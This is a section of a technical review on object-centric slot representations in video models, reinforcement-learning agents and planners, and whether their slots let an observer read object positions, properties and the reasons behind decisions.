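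### How SAVi misses a late arrival

Duplication can also make a model miss a different object. Wu and colleagues found this when they trained SAVi on CLEVRER, where objects enter from various directions throughout a video. They used seven slots for scenes of at most six objects, which should have been enough. One of their example clips starts with two objects and four empty slots. When a red cube enters, all four empty slots attend to it. Another object then enters from the top right corner, and no slot is left to represent it. In such cases the new object has no slot until an earlier one leaves the scene.

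The empty slots behave alike because their vectors are almost the same. The squared distance between two of them is generally below 0.05, which over 128 entries is a typical difference of 0.02 per entry. Two exactly equal slots would produce the same query, so they would score every feature equally and the softmax would give them equal shares. Each would get at most half of the cube's features, but the weighted mean would still give both the cube's average feature at full strength. The recurrent unit and the prediction step use the same weights for every slot, so the two slots would still be identical after the frame, and no later frame could separate them.

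Slots that are only nearly equal behave in almost the same way. If one scores 0.1 higher than the other against the cube's features, their relative shares are 0.525 and 0.475, and both still receive roughly the cube's average feature. Competition separates slots that match different features, but the features of one plain cube are very similar. The version of SAVi that Wu and colleagues trained gave each slot its own learned starting vector, yet its empty slots still became nearly identical.

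The exact case can occur in conditional SAVi, where Kipf and colleagues give every slot without a hint the same placeholder input, such as -1 for each bounding-box coordinate. These slots start out equal and, by the argument above, stay equal. Kipf and colleagues confirmed to Wu and colleagues that they had not tested SAVi on data where several objects enter during the video, so they did not run into this problem. The unconditional SAVi models showed some ability to separate slots over time. Their FG-ARI rose on clips longer than the six-frame training segments, partly because objects left the view and partly, Kipf and colleagues believe, because extra frames help to break the symmetry between slots.

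Wu and colleagues broke the symmetry with noise. In place of the prediction step's output, a small network with two layers computes a mean and a variance for every slot, and the model draws the starting slots for the next frame at random:

$$(\mu_{t+1}, \log \sigma_{t+1}^2) = \text{MLP}(f_{\text{trans}}(S_t)), \qquad \tilde S_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_{t+1}, \sigma_{t+1}^2)$$

Here $f_{\text{trans}}$ is SAVi's usual prediction step. Noise makes a frame harder to reconstruct, so training on reconstruction alone would tend to shrink the variance to nothing. An added loss, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a distribution with the same mean and a fixed standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, works against this:

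$$\mathcal{L}_{KL} = \log \frac{\hat\sigma}{\sigma_{t+1}} + \frac{\sigma_{t+1}^2}{2\hat\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

Wu and colleagues set $\hat\sigma$ to 0.1 and the weight of this loss to 0.0001. The loss is zero when the standard deviation is 0.1 and about 1.8 when it is 0.01, and it grows without limit as the deviation approaches zero. The loss does not constrain the mean, so a slot can still carry its object forward.

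With noise of standard deviation 0.1, two slots with the same mean have an expected squared distance of 2 × 128 × 0.01 = 2.56, about fifty times that between the original empty slots. One of them is then likely to match a new object clearly better than the other. More noise would separate the slots further but also make them more likely to lose their objects between frames. Wu and colleagues chose 0.1 to break the symmetry without disrupting the order of the slots. They report that the modified model detects all objects throughout the video, but they give no score. They used the modification only on CLEVRER, since in their other datasets every object is present from the start.

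An observer can watch for both stages of the failure without labels. Several nearly identical slots in the current frame are a warning that the next object to arrive may occupy all of them. An object with no slot should be missing from the decoded image or blurred into the background, so the decoded image will differ from the camera image at that place. A rollout gives no such warning, because the missing object has no slot to start from and the predicted future omits every collision it would cause.

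### Correct answers from the wrong slots

A system can answer questions about a scene correctly while its slots are badly divided. Singh and colleagues distinguish two ways in which this happens. In localization fragmentation, the model captures what an object is but its mask is in the wrong place. In representation fragmentation, several slots encode one object. Grounded accuracy, a measure that existed already, deals with masks only:

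$$\text{G-Acc} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \cdot \text{mIoU}(P_i, M_i)$$

For question $i$ of $N$, $c_i$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, $P_i$ is the predicted mask, and $M_i$ is the true mask of the objects needed for the answer. G-Acc can still give full credit if the two half-cubes together cover the cube.

The score described earlier, which uses only the masks of the most influential slots, is their alternative. Its full name is attribution-aware grounded accuracy, or AwGA:

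$$\text{AwGA} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \cdot \text{mIoU}(P_i^{K}, M_i)$$

Here $P_i^{K}$ is the union of the masks of the K most influential slots. K is set to the number of objects in the true mask, so it needs no tuning.

Suppose the system correctly answers "red" when asked what color the cube is, with K = 1. If the cube is split evenly between two slots, the best slot covers half of it and the question scores 0.5. A slot that merges the cube with an equally large sphere also scores 0.5, and one that mixes it with three times its area of floor scores 0.25. With duplicates, the score can be 0 if one copy is assigned every pixel while the answer depends on the other. Any of these four faults can therefore lower AwGA, but a low score does not identify which one occurred.

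The table shows results with Phi-2, the smaller of the two language models that Singh and colleagues used, on 10,000 questions about photographs. DINOSAURv2 is DINOSAUR with a newer pretrained vision network, and FT-DINOSAUR also fine-tunes that network. mFRESA, the researchers' own baseline, reconstructs pixels, pretrained features and edge patterns together. The last column divides AwGA by accuracy, which gives the average overlap among correctly answered questions.

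| Model | Accuracy | G-Acc | AwGA | AwGA as a share of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mFRESA | 67.58 | 39.20 | 13.91 | 20.6% |
| DINOSAURv2 | 66.27 | 32.40 | 11.92 | 18.0% |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 61.05 | 33.94 | 13.25 | 21.7% |
| DINOSAUR | 60.13 | 30.80 | 11.64 | 19.4% |

DINOSAURv2 answers five percentage points more questions correctly than FT-DINOSAUR but has a lower AwGA. Even when an answer is correct, the slots it depended on overlap the relevant objects by only 18 to 22 percent across the eight models compared.

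The scores depend heavily on how one measures influence, so we can't conclude that four fifths of the correct answers come from the wrong slots. With integrated gradients, a method that adds up a slot's influence along a path from a neutral input to the real one, mFRESA's score falls from 13.91 to 9.48. The order of the models is more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two methods. Singh and colleagues trained the language model only once for each set of slots, because each run takes about a day on eight large graphics cards, so gaps of a point or less may be chance.

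AwGA needs the true masks, but the attribution step can be done without them. When a reviewer asks a robot's model where the cup is, the masks of the most influential slots can be shown beside the answer. The reviewer can then distrust the answer if it depended mostly on the plate.

### How many slots

Surplus slots are an obvious cause of split and duplicated objects. A decoder can draw a cube from two half-cubes as well as from one whole cube, so reconstruction error doesn't discourage the split. The damage is small on simple images. When Locatello and colleagues trained Slot Attention on CLEVR6 with eleven slots instead of seven, segmentation became only slightly worse. Using ten slots instead of six may even have helped the version trained on property labels. The paper concludes that a rough upper bound on the number of objects is a reasonable choice for the number of slots.

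For video, setting the number of slots to an upper bound on the number of objects is not enough, as CLEVRER showed. A slot count that suits the frame with the most objects leaves several slots empty in the others. Occlusion frees more slots. Once the hidden kayaker's slot from the previous section has moved onto the hull, the hull occupies two slots.

Results from Temporal Slot Activation (TSA), the method of Nguyen and colleagues, suggest that surplus slots do more damage on real footage. On YouTube-VIS HQ, a version of YouTube-VIS with refined masks, adding only TSA's penalty on high activation scores raised FG-ARI from 58.6 to 72.2 and mBO from 41.3 to 50.5. Without any penalty, about 80 percent of the activation scores were above 0.8, so nearly every slot stayed on in every frame. These videos are short and contain few long occlusions, so much of the gain probably comes from removing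 surplus slots. Each figure is from a single training run.

Nguyen and colleagues describe three other methods that adapt the number of slots more directly. SOLV, a video model from 2023, merges slots whose vectors have a high cosine similarity. AdaSlot predicts which slots an image needs and hides the others from the decoder. MetaSlot (2025) assigns each slot to an entry in a learned list of prototypes and removes slots that land on the same entry. Merging by similarity should work well on duplicates, but less well on a divided object whose parts look different, such as a cup with a white body and a black handle. All three methods may also treat two identical cups as one cup stored twice, unless their slots differ enough in position. None of the three can separate objects that share a slot, because that requires more slots instead of fewer.

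All three methods merge or drop slots based only on the current frame, so they treat a cup hidden behind a box like a cup that was never there. According to Nguyen and colleagues, SOLV would merge the hidden cup's slot into the box's slot, and AdaSlot and MetaSlot would drop it. This removes the surplus slot but also loses the record of the cup, and nothing in these methods restores it when the cup reappears. TSA keeps the record but uses a fixed total number of slots, and its designers leave combining the two approaches to future work.

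Training can also be designed to prevent the split. Moon, Seong and Heo (2026) call their method a reconstruction-guided slot curriculum. Nguyen and colleagues describe this line of work as increasing the number of available slots during training. With few slots at the start, each one has to cover a large region, which should favor whole objects over fragments. The name suggests that reconstruction quality determines where or when new slots appear. Early in such a schedule, the model presumably risks merging separate objects because it has too few slots.

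### When parts are the right objects

Every score in this section treats the labeled object as the correct unit, but Kipf and colleagues regard the notion of an object as ambiguous and task-dependent. A robot that has to lift a cup by its handle needs the handle's position, which may be harder to read from a single slot for the whole cup. The whole cup is the better unit for checking whether it will clear the edge of a plate.

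Kipf and colleagues call their evidence anecdotal. It consists of two clips, including the one described earlier, in which SAVi followed two toy fists as a pair or one by one, depending on the boxes it was given. Their dataset has no labels for parts, so they could not score how accurately the slots followed them. They prefer dividing objects on request to using a model that always stores a full hierarchy of parts and wholes.

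The user chose the division between the fists, whereas training determined where the cube was divided. A user who draws a box around the left fist knows what the slot is supposed to hold, and the slot's position is the one they asked for. The cube's readings of 0.8 and 1.2 therefore don't correspond to anything the user asked about. The user can fix this too by drawing a single box around the cube as a hint to use one slot.

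Parts that a model finds without hints are useful only if the model divides objects the same way every time. Suppose the body of a cup covers 900 pixels centered 50 pixels from the left edge of the image, and its handle covers 100 pixels centered at 80. If the handle has its own slot in one frame and shares the body's slot in the next, the center of the body slot's mask shifts from 50 to 53, and a cup at rest appears to move 3 pixels between those frames.

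## What slot-based agents and planners let an observer read

Slots matter most when a robot acts on them. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a numerical reward. It usually has a policy network, which chooses actions, and a value network, which estimates future reward. A planner instead uses a world model to predict the outcomes of many action sequences, then executes the sequence with the best predicted outcome. In both cases an observer may want to know what the model predicts for a particular object and which object a decision depended on. Developers mostly report the reward collected or the share of tasks completed, which are poor guides to whether anyone can read the slots.

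### Agents without a world model

Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, tested slots in agents that act without predicting the future. They pretrained several encoders, including Slot Attention, on images of randomly placed shapes. A Transformer then combined each frame's slots into a single vector and passed it to the policy and value networks.

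One of their tasks comes close to testing whether properties are readable from slots. The agent must move to the only object whose color or shape differs from the rest, and the odd property changes from episode to episode. An agent can do this reliably only if its slots carry each object's color and shape in a usable form. On this task and a similar one, agents with pretrained slots did far better than agents with one vector per image or per image region, and only slightly worse than agents given the true object states. Slots gave no such advantage when the task was to reach or push a fixed target.

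Yoon and colleagues kept their two-dimensional scenes simple so that the encoders would segment them well. Their comparison doesn't show how an agent performs with bad slots. They also call property prediction an indirect measure of slots, since they want to know how well the agent performs, but task success is the indirect measure for an observer who wants to know where an object is.

### SOLD

*SOLD* (Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues, 2024) builds a world model on SAVi slots and adds the action input and reward prediction that SlotFormer lacks. Its dynamics model predicts the next slots from the past slots and the robot's actions. It alternates between attention that links each slot to its own past and attention that links the slots of the same frame. Like SlotFormer, it is trained with a slot loss and an image loss. The policy and value networks then learn entirely from imagined rollouts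 of 15 steps.

The model can decode each predicted slot into an image and a mask. Mosbach and colleagues show a 50-frame rollout from a single observed frame, in which the blocks and the robot stay in separate slots and a red sphere stays in the right place while hidden. They judge these rollouts by eye. One frame is presumably enough because the blocks start at rest and the actions determine how the arm moves, so the example is only weak evidence of how well the slots store velocity.

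The robot occupies three slots, which hold different parts such as the jaws of the gripper. An observer can follow a single jaw, which is useful for checking a grasp, but needs all three slots to locate the robot.

Like Yoon and colleagues, Mosbach and colleagues include tasks where the target is the object whose color differs from the others. SOLD reached it in 91.8 percent of episodes, compared with 31.4 percent for the better of two leading agents without slots. This is good evidence that the policy can use color, but it does not show how accurately a probe could read it.

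Mosbach and colleagues pretrained SAVi on videos of a robot acting at random, which rarely lifts a block. When they froze the encoder and decoder after this stage, blocks dissolved in the reconstruction as the robot picked them up in the lifting tasks. Continued training solved this, but it also changes the slots, so a probe trained on the early ones may give wrong readings later. It is safer to train the probe, or at least retest it, on slots from the finished agent.

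### STICA

*Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) introduced STICA, an agent that learns its slots from scratch while learning its task. Its main test is a navigation benchmark with a first-person camera, so objects constantly enter and leave the view.

STICA turns each slot into 16 variables with eight possible values each. A slot can therefore hold at most 48 bits about its object, three per variable, and a probe on these values can return only a finite set of positions. A separate learned vector, the same in every frame, represents the background. Nishimoto and Matsubara found that without that vector, the object slots contained faint traces of the background and the background slot contained leftover shadows of objects.

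Because STICA uses a broadcast decoder, each predicted slot again has its own picture and mask. In one rollout, a purple cube leaves the view and returns in the same slot. In another, a green target button turns yellow when the agent touches it, and the slot keeps following it. An observer could tell from the color alone that the task is complete.

In a third rollout, the purple cube disappears and a blue circle then moves to a different slot. Nishimoto and Matsubara say this causes no problem because slots are unordered. That is right for STICA, whose networks treat the slots as a set and whose training loss rematches predicted slots with encoded slots each time. But an observer who subtracts a slot's positions in consecutive frames would get a false velocity for the circle. When the view contains fewer than five objects, a spare slot tends to pick up the horizon, which an observer must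 also recognize and ignore.

STICA's scores are weak evidence of how well it predicts individual objects. On average, it collected more reward than three agents without slots, but in tests on two tasks, replacing a whole-scene world model with a slot-based one brought only a marginal gain. Most of the improvement came from changes to the policy and value networks.

### ObjectZero, C-JEPA and Slot-MPC

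ObjectZero, an agent by Vakhitov and colleagues, predicts slots with a graph neural network, which updates each slot using messages computed between every pair of slots. A tree search then explores many possible action sequences, with a set of predicted slots at every branch, so in principle an observer could read each object in each imagined future. However, Vakhitov and colleagues show only the encoder's attention maps for observed frames. One of the two encoders they use draws the image from all slots together, and the other, DINOSAUR, reconstructs pretrained features instead of pixels, so neither gives each slot its own picture.

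Both encoders are trained on frames from random actions and then frozen. One of the two tasks is to lift a cube. SOLD's dissolving blocks are a reason to check whether a slot still represents the cube once it is in the air, although DINOSAUR's pretrained features may make this failure less likely. ObjectZero roughly matched the reward and success of the same search algorithm run on a state without slots.

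*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) also drops the decoder. Its model, C-JEPA, takes slots from VideoSAUR and learns only to predict slots. During training, it hides the recent history of one or more slots but keeps the earliest frame, so the predictor can identify each missing object. The predictor must use the other objects and the robot's actions to infer the hidden history. Assuming each slot holds one object, Nam and colleagues prove that a predictor ignoring the relevant objects cannot reach the lowest possible error on this task.

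The user supplies an image of the goal, and the planner looks for actions that bring the predicted slots close to the goal's slots. In the test task, PushT, a round pusher has to move a T-shaped block into a given position. C-JEPA succeeded in 88.67 percent of attempts, compared with 76.00 percent for the same model without hidden slots and 91.33 percent for DINO-WM, which predicts 196 image patches instead of slots. C-JEPA's input is about 1 percent the size of DINO-WM's, which made planning more than eight times faster.

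C-JEPA was also tested on CLEVRER questions using Aloe, the Transformer that Wu and colleagues used with SlotFormer. With SAVi slots and no image loss, it reached 83.88 percent accuracy. SlotFormer's accuracy fell from 79.44 to 44.94 percent when Nam and colleagues removed its image loss. CLEVRER questions identify objects by color, shape and material, so a model that loses those properties should do badly. SlotFormer's drop therefore fits the earlier observation that the image loss preserves them. C-JEPA evidently preserves them by other means, at least in a form that a large trained network can use. An observer can't check them against a picture, because C-JEPA never decodes a predicted slot.

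Slot-MPC also samples action sequences and predicts their outcomes in slot space. Its predictor trains on frames as well as slots, so an observer should be able to turn its predictions into images. Nazirjonov and colleagues point out that Slot-MPC and C-JEPA were both tested only in conditions like those in training.

The main results for SOLD, STICA, ObjectZero and C-JEPA include no measured error for any object's position, color, shape or velocity. The evidence that these agents' slots are readable is selected pictures and success on tasks that seem to require information about these properties.

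### Planning success and slot quality

Nazirjonov and colleagues tested whether better slots lead to better planning. They kept C-JEPA's predictor and planner but took the slots from SlotContrast, which trains each slot to resemble its own next value. They saved the encoder at several stages of training, as its slots went from poor to good, and trained a separate world model on each saved version. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted slots end closest to the goal's, and repeats this for 30 rounds.

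On PushT, success rose with mask quality (the correlation was 0.96 for whole-video FG-ARI and 0.94 for mBO), but the gains leveled off at the top of the range. These figures come from successive versions of one encoder, and other properties of a network also improve during training, so the correlation doesn't prove that better masks caused the success.

This link was weak in the second task, OGBench-Cube, in which a robot arm moves a cube. Success leveled off early, partly because the mask scores depend mostly on the large arm and hardly at all on the small cube. A random policy already succeeds 48 percent of the time, since only the cube's final position counts. The arm also shared a slot with its shadow, so the slots did not match objects exactly.

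Nazirjonov and colleagues then compared SlotContrast with VideoSAUR, which binds objects to slots poorly on PushT. It splits objects between slots, mixes them with the background, and divides the image into patches that cut across object borders. The table gives success rates with and without two aids that C-JEPA uses. One is body-state input (proprioception), which gives the model the robot's own state as numbers. The other is hidden slots, which the model must fill in during training.

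| Slots | Body-state input | No hidden slots | One hidden slot | Two hidden slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | yes | 85.3 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| SlotContrast | no | 84.7 | 72.0 | 34.0 |
| VideoSAUR | yes | 73.3 | 85.3 | 83.3 |
| VideoSAUR | no | 74.7 | 52.0 | 49.3 |

The model with well-bound slots reached 84.7 percent success without aids. The model with badly bound slots reached 74.7 percent without aids and 85.3 percent with both aids. Each figure averages three training runs tested on 50 goals each, so the difference between 84.7 and 85.3 percent is one attempt out of 150. An observer could not tell from these two scores alone which model represents the T-block in one slot and which splits it across several.

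The table also casts doubt on Nam and colleagues' explanation that hiding slots helps by teaching the model how objects interact. In the table, hiding slots helps only VideoSAUR, and only together with body-state input. Nazirjonov and colleagues suspect that the model learns to rely on the body state as a shortcut. They conclude that hiding slots and adding body-state input make up for weak slots.

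A planner can do without readable slots because its cost adds up the differences over all of them. Return to the cup at position $c$ and the plate at position $p$, with goals $c_g$ and $p_g$, and write $\Delta c = c - c_g$ and $\Delta p = p - p_g$. A model that stores $c$ in one slot and $p$ in the other has the cost $\Delta c^2 + \Delta p^2$. A model that stores $c+p$ and $c-p$ has the cost

$$(\Delta c + \Delta p)^2 + (\Delta c - \Delta p)^2 = 2\,(\Delta c^2 + \Delta p^2)$$

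The second cost is twice the first for every plan, so both planners rank the plans in the same order. If the two models predict equally well, the planners choose the same actions, even though neither slot of the second model describes the cup. The same holds for any rotation that mixes the entries of all the slots.

Replanning also hides prediction errors. After executing a plan, the planner starts again from new frames, so it can correct a misplaced block. It can therefore succeed even when some predicted positions are wrong, so a high success rate doesn't show that a position readout is accurate. Developers would have to measure the readout's accuracy directly, which Nazirjonov and colleagues did not do for either encoder.

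When objects changed color in the PushT planning tests, the slot-based model kept the highest success and DINO-WM's success fell only moderately. Success collapsed for LeWM, which stores the whole scene in one vector and learned without pretrained features. DINO-WM has no slots but uses similar pretrained features, so those features probably explain most of the robustness to color changes. Every model failed when objects changed shape, because a new shape changes what happens on contact.

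### Which object a decision depended on

Mosbach and colleagues show which slots SOLD's policy attends to, and Nishimoto and Matsubara do the same for STICA. In one pushing task, SOLD's policy attends mainly to the robot and the green cube to be pushed, and little to the distractors. It also attends to a slot from 15 steps earlier, when the red sphere that marks the goal was last visible. STICA's value network attends almost only to the target, while its policy network also attends to some of the obstacles.

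Such maps help spot a policy that relies on something irrelevant, but they don't establish which object caused a decision. The policy, reward and value networks of these agents combine information from every slot, and information about one object can reach the output through another object's slot.

STICA makes this easy to calculate. For each slot k, a small network estimates the probability $p_k$ that its object matters for the decision. STICA multiplies the attention from the action to slot k by $p_k$, and the attention from slot j to slot k by

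$$p_j p_k + (1 - p_j)(1 - p_k)$$

and then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Suppose a button has a probability of 0.9, a cube 0.5 and the horizon 0.05, and ordinary attention would give each of them 30 percent of the action's attention and leave 10 percent for the action's own vector. After the adjustment, the button gets 50 percent, the cube 28 percent and the horizon 3 percent.

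The factor between the cube and every other slot, including the seemingly irrelevant horizon, is 0.5. So after rescaling, the cube's vector draws on the horizon as strongly, relative to the other slots, as it would without the adjustment. In the next layer, 28 percent of the action's information comes from the cube's vector, which now includes some of the horizon. An attention map would show all of that information as coming from the cube. STICA's policy network has ten such layers.

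Without the separate background vector, STICA's slots looked only slightly less clean, but the policy and value networks spread their attention over the whole scene. Nishimoto and Matsubara think the networks used traces of objects in the background. An observer comparing only the decoded pictures would have missed most of this change.

ObjectZero adds up the slots before it computes a value:

$$v = \text{MLP}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{K} \text{node}\Big(s_i,\ \sum_{j \ne i} \text{edge}(s_i, s_j)\Big)\right)$$

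Here $s_i$ is slot i, and node, edge and MLP are small learned networks. Every slot appears in its own term and, through the edge network, in all the others, so moving the cup changes every term of the sum, including the plate's.

Some decisions depend on two objects jointly, so no method can attribute them to just one. Suppose a value network outputs 1 if the robot's finger touches the target and 0 otherwise. When they touch, deleting either object's slot changes the value from 1 to 0, so each object appears to account for the whole value. The contact readout that Wu and colleagues used for Physion handles this better because it identifies the highest-scoring pair of slots.

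Splitting an object across slots causes the opposite error. SOLD's robot occupies three slots, and deleting one of them may hardly change the value if the other two still show where the robot is. Testing the slots one at a time could therefore make the robot look irrelevant. An observer should delete or change all of an object's slots together, which requires knowing which slots belong to it.

The cost is easier to break down in planners that compare slots with a goal. If the cup is 0.3 from its goal and the plate is already in place, the model with one object per slot has costs of 0.09 for the cup's slot and 0 for the plate's, so an observer can see that the planner still has to move the cup. In the model that stores $c+p$ and $c-p$, both slots have a cost of 0.09, so an observer could wrongly conclude that both objects are out of place.

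VideoSAUR's slots can change order. For every candidate plan, C-JEPA's planner pairs the predicted slots with the goal's slots in whatever way gives the lowest cost, so the cost of slot 2 may refer to different parts of the goal image in different plans.

### Slots made of named numbers

*SCOUT* (Raj and Xiao, 2026) avoids the readout problem by giving each slot a fixed meaning. The system helps a robot find and move objects on a crowded shelf. Each slot consists of seven numbers, of which three give the object's center, three give its size and one gives the probability that it exists. The dynamics model predicts how far each object moves after an action such as pulling a box forward, so an observer can read the predicted position without a probe. The planner also uses these numbers to compute which objects block the way to the target.

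SCOUT succeeded in 80.8 percent of simulated attempts, and its failures could be traced to specific causes. In 7.6 percent of all attempts, it failed because it wrongly reconstructed the hidden part of the shelf, for example by missing an object. Another 5.2 percent failed because it wrongly predicted an action's effect, 4.8 percent because it lacked feasible moves, and 1.6 percent because the search made a poor choice. A similar analysis of C-JEPA would first need a reliable way to turn its slots into positions.

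SCOUT's slots depend on depth cameras in known positions, a large pretrained model that estimates the three-dimensional shape of each visible object, and training data from a simulator, so they don't emerge from unlabeled video. Its seven numbers also leave out color and orientation. An observer can use them to read where a cup will be after the robot pulls it forward, but not whether it has tipped over.

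## Whether slots are easier to inspect than other representations

SCOUT's slots are readable because its designers fixed the meaning of every number in them. Slots learned from unlabeled video lack this advantage over other learned representations, since anyone can train a probe on the output of any frozen network. Slots are useful for inspection only if they make the same facts easier to extract and the model uses those facts.

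### Questions answered from slots and from patches

The strongest alternative is a large vision network pretrained on many millions of images, such as DINOv2. It cuts an image into square patches and outputs one vector per patch, so a cup may be spread over a dozen vectors, some of which also cover the table.

Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering*, compared 15 representations by how well a second network could answer questions from them. They trained 684 Transformers, with 2, 5 or 15 layers, to pick an answer from a fixed list given a question and an image's representation. A typical question asks how many tiny green objects share the purple cube's material. If a two-layer Transformer can answer questions from a representation, the information in it is more accessible than in one that needs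 15 layers.

With 15 layers, the pretrained networks DINOv2, CLIP and MAE did about as well as or slightly better than the best slot models on synthetic scenes, without being tuned to those scenes. With two layers, DINOv2 fell behind DINOSAURv2 on CLEVRTEX, Multi-dSprites and the photographs of GQA, but with five or more it almost caught up. DINOSAURv2 runs Slot Attention on DINOv2's features, so it can only rearrange or discard what DINOv2 supplies. Grouping the features into slots therefore added no information about the image, but it made the information easier to extract. On CLEVR, DINOSAURv2 did slightly worse than DINOv2, which Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues attribute to its sensitivity to training settings.

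Storing the whole scene in one vector worked much worse than storing it in slots. A VAE with a 20-layer reader, eight times as many images and five times as many training steps still did not match Slot Attention with a two-layer reader. This agrees with the autoencoder comparison by Dittadi and colleagues.

Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues also ran ordinary property probes. For most properties, the probe scores correlated strongly with accuracy on the questions, so a small probe is a reasonable substitute for the larger test. Segmentation scores were not a reasonable substitute. On CLEVRTEX, a Slot Attention model with a stronger image network had the second-best ARI but answered questions poorly, while STEVE segmented poorly and had the second-best accuracy. Dittadi and colleagues had found that FG-ARI tracked probe scores, but they used other models and a much smaller network to read the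 slots. STEVE is awkward to inspect because its slots hold the information needed to answer the questions, but the masks that should show which object each slot describes are unreliable.

Singh and colleagues tested a language model by giving it seven slots per image, 196 patch vectors from DINOv2, or random noise. The table shows percent accuracy with Phi-2, using the best of their eight slot models for each test.

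| Test | Noise | Best slot model | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA: questions about photographs | 38.20 | 53.90 | 57.77 |
| POPE: whether an object is present | 64.92 | 82.12 | 82.01 |
| OOD-CV: unusual textures and backgrounds | 50.98 | 55.57 | 58.00 |
| CVQA: counts after an imagined change | 28.00 | 39.13 | 36.96 |
| SugarCrepe: choosing the correct caption | 49.42 | 77.27 | 82.05 |
| NaturalBench: question pairs that defeat guessing | 0.42 | 4.21 | 8.42 |

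On GQA, the slots gave 80 percent of DINOv2's improvement over noise with one twenty-eighth as many vectors. They did as well as DINOv2 at detecting whether an object is present. They did worst on NaturalBench, which requires a model to recognize objects, attach the right attributes to each and relate them to one another. Slots should make attaching attributes to objects easy, but they may have fallen short because seven slots are too few for a busy photograph, so several objects have to share one.

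The slots lost their advantage on counting questions when the reader was a larger language model, Qwen2-7B. DINOv2 then scored 45.74 and the best slot model 42.34. Picking the best of eight models for each test also slightly favors the slots.

The advantage of slots over patches is that there are fewer of them and a shallow probe can read them. Neither study suggests that slots contain more information. Their advantage helps a person more than it helps a large network, since a reviewer can look at seven slot vectors one at a time, each with its mask, but can't do the same with 196 patch vectors.

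### Probes on planners without slots

For planning, the alternatives to slots are world models that predict patches or a single vector. DINO-WM, the patch-based planner that C-JEPA was compared with, predicts the future DINOv2 features of an image. LeWM compresses each frame into one vector of 192 numbers and learns to predict the next vector, with a penalty that keeps it from mapping every frame to the same vector. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes and small networks to read physical quantities from both models' representations. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true values in the PushT and OGBench-Cube tasks.

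| Quantity | DINO-WM, linear | DINO-WM, small network | LeWM, linear | LeWM, small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher position (PushT) | 0.977 | 0.999 | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| Block position (PushT) | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.999 |
| Block angle (PushT) | 0.979 | 0.995 | 0.902 | 0.990 |
| Robot hand position (Cube) | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.998 |
| Robot hand rotation (Cube) | 0.828 | 0.917 | 0.124 | 0.213 |
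| Arm joint velocity (Cube) | 0.763 | 0.852 | 0.095 | 0.386 |

Position can clearly be read without slots. The small network read the block's position from LeWM, which has no slots, with a mean squared error of 0.001. The published errors appear to be for quantities rescaled to a variance of 1. If so, and if the block's positions were spread evenly over a 224-pixel image, the error would be about 2 pixels on each axis.

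Correlation is a lenient score, however, because it ignores a wrong offset or scale. For a quantity with variance 1, a well-fitted linear probe has a mean squared error of

$$\text{MSE} = 1 - r^2$$

For LeWM's linear probe of the block's position, the formula gives 0.028, close to the 0.029 that Maes and colleagues report. For the pusher's position in DINO-WM, the formula gives 0.045, but the reported error is 1.888. That is worse than always guessing the mean, which would give an error of 1, despite a correlation of 0.977. The probe's predictions track the true position but are badly offset or scaled. The features are probably not at fault, since the small network's error was only 0.003.

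The velocity scores need similar caution. DINOv2 processes one frame at a time, and a single frame does not show motion. A scripted policy generated the training data for the cube task, so the arm's pose probably predicts how it is about to move. A probe that relies on this could fail when a different policy controls the arm.

These tasks also avoid the problem that slots are meant to solve. PushT has one pusher and one block, so a probe can have one set of outputs for each. With six similar cups on a table, the probe would have to output the properties of all six at once, and autoencoders without slots did worse in that situation. Maes and colleagues did not include a slot model in their probe tables or report probes for color or shape, so their results show that a single vector can be enough in simple scenes, but not how it compares with slots in crowded ones.

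Decoders can also turn these planners' predictions into pictures. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, trained a separate decoder to turn patch features into images, and Maes and colleagues trained one for LeWM's vector. Neither decoder influences the planner. Like a probe, such a decoder is trained to extract information from the representation, but it has to draw something even where the vector holds no information. In the cube task, LeWM's decoded rollouts kept the cube's movement but lost the hand's rotation, consistent with the low probe scores. A reviewer who sees a hand drawn at some angle can't tell from the picture alone whether the model predicted that angle.

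LeWM can also flag events that contradict its predictions. Maes and colleagues measured how far the predicted vector was from the vector of the frame that followed. The difference jumped when an object teleported, but it rose much less, and not significantly, when an object changed color. Because LeWM has a single vector, the result is one number for the whole scene. With slots, an observer could compute the difference for each slot,

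$$e_n = \lVert \hat s_n - s_n \rVert^2$$

and see that the cup's slot was responsible. A slot swap would cause a false alarm, with two slots showing a large difference at the same moment.

### Whether a slot reveals its neighbors

If the cup's slot also carries information about the plate, a probe may read the plate's color from it and report it as the cup's. Xie, Morcos and colleagues (2022), in *COAT*, tested a related property. Take scene A and add two blue cubes to get scene B. Then add the same cubes in the same places to scene C to get scene D. If a representation $z$ treats objects as separate parts, the addition should change it in the same way both times:

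$$z_B - z_A + z_C = z_D$$

The score is 1 if this holds exactly and 0 if the result is no closer to $z_D$ than to the representation of a random scene. Xie and colleagues used 1,600 sets of four CLEVR scenes in which objects overlap heavily. They also scored raw pixels as a baseline, because subtracting and adding images already works well when objects do not overlap.

| Representation | Score, overlapping objects |
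|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 75.5% |
| Slot Attention | 48.6% |
| Slot Attention, duplicate slots removed | 60.7% |
| Slot Attention, duplicate and invisible slots removed | 77.1% |

Slot Attention scored well below raw pixels despite an ARI of 95.5 percent. The causes were duplicated objects and what Xie and colleagues call invisible slots, which contribute nothing to the decoded image but still have contents that vary from scene to scene. A probe applied to such a slot would indicate an object that is not there. Xie and colleagues could identify invisible slots only with the decoder's masks, so an observer who has only the vectors can't remove them this way.

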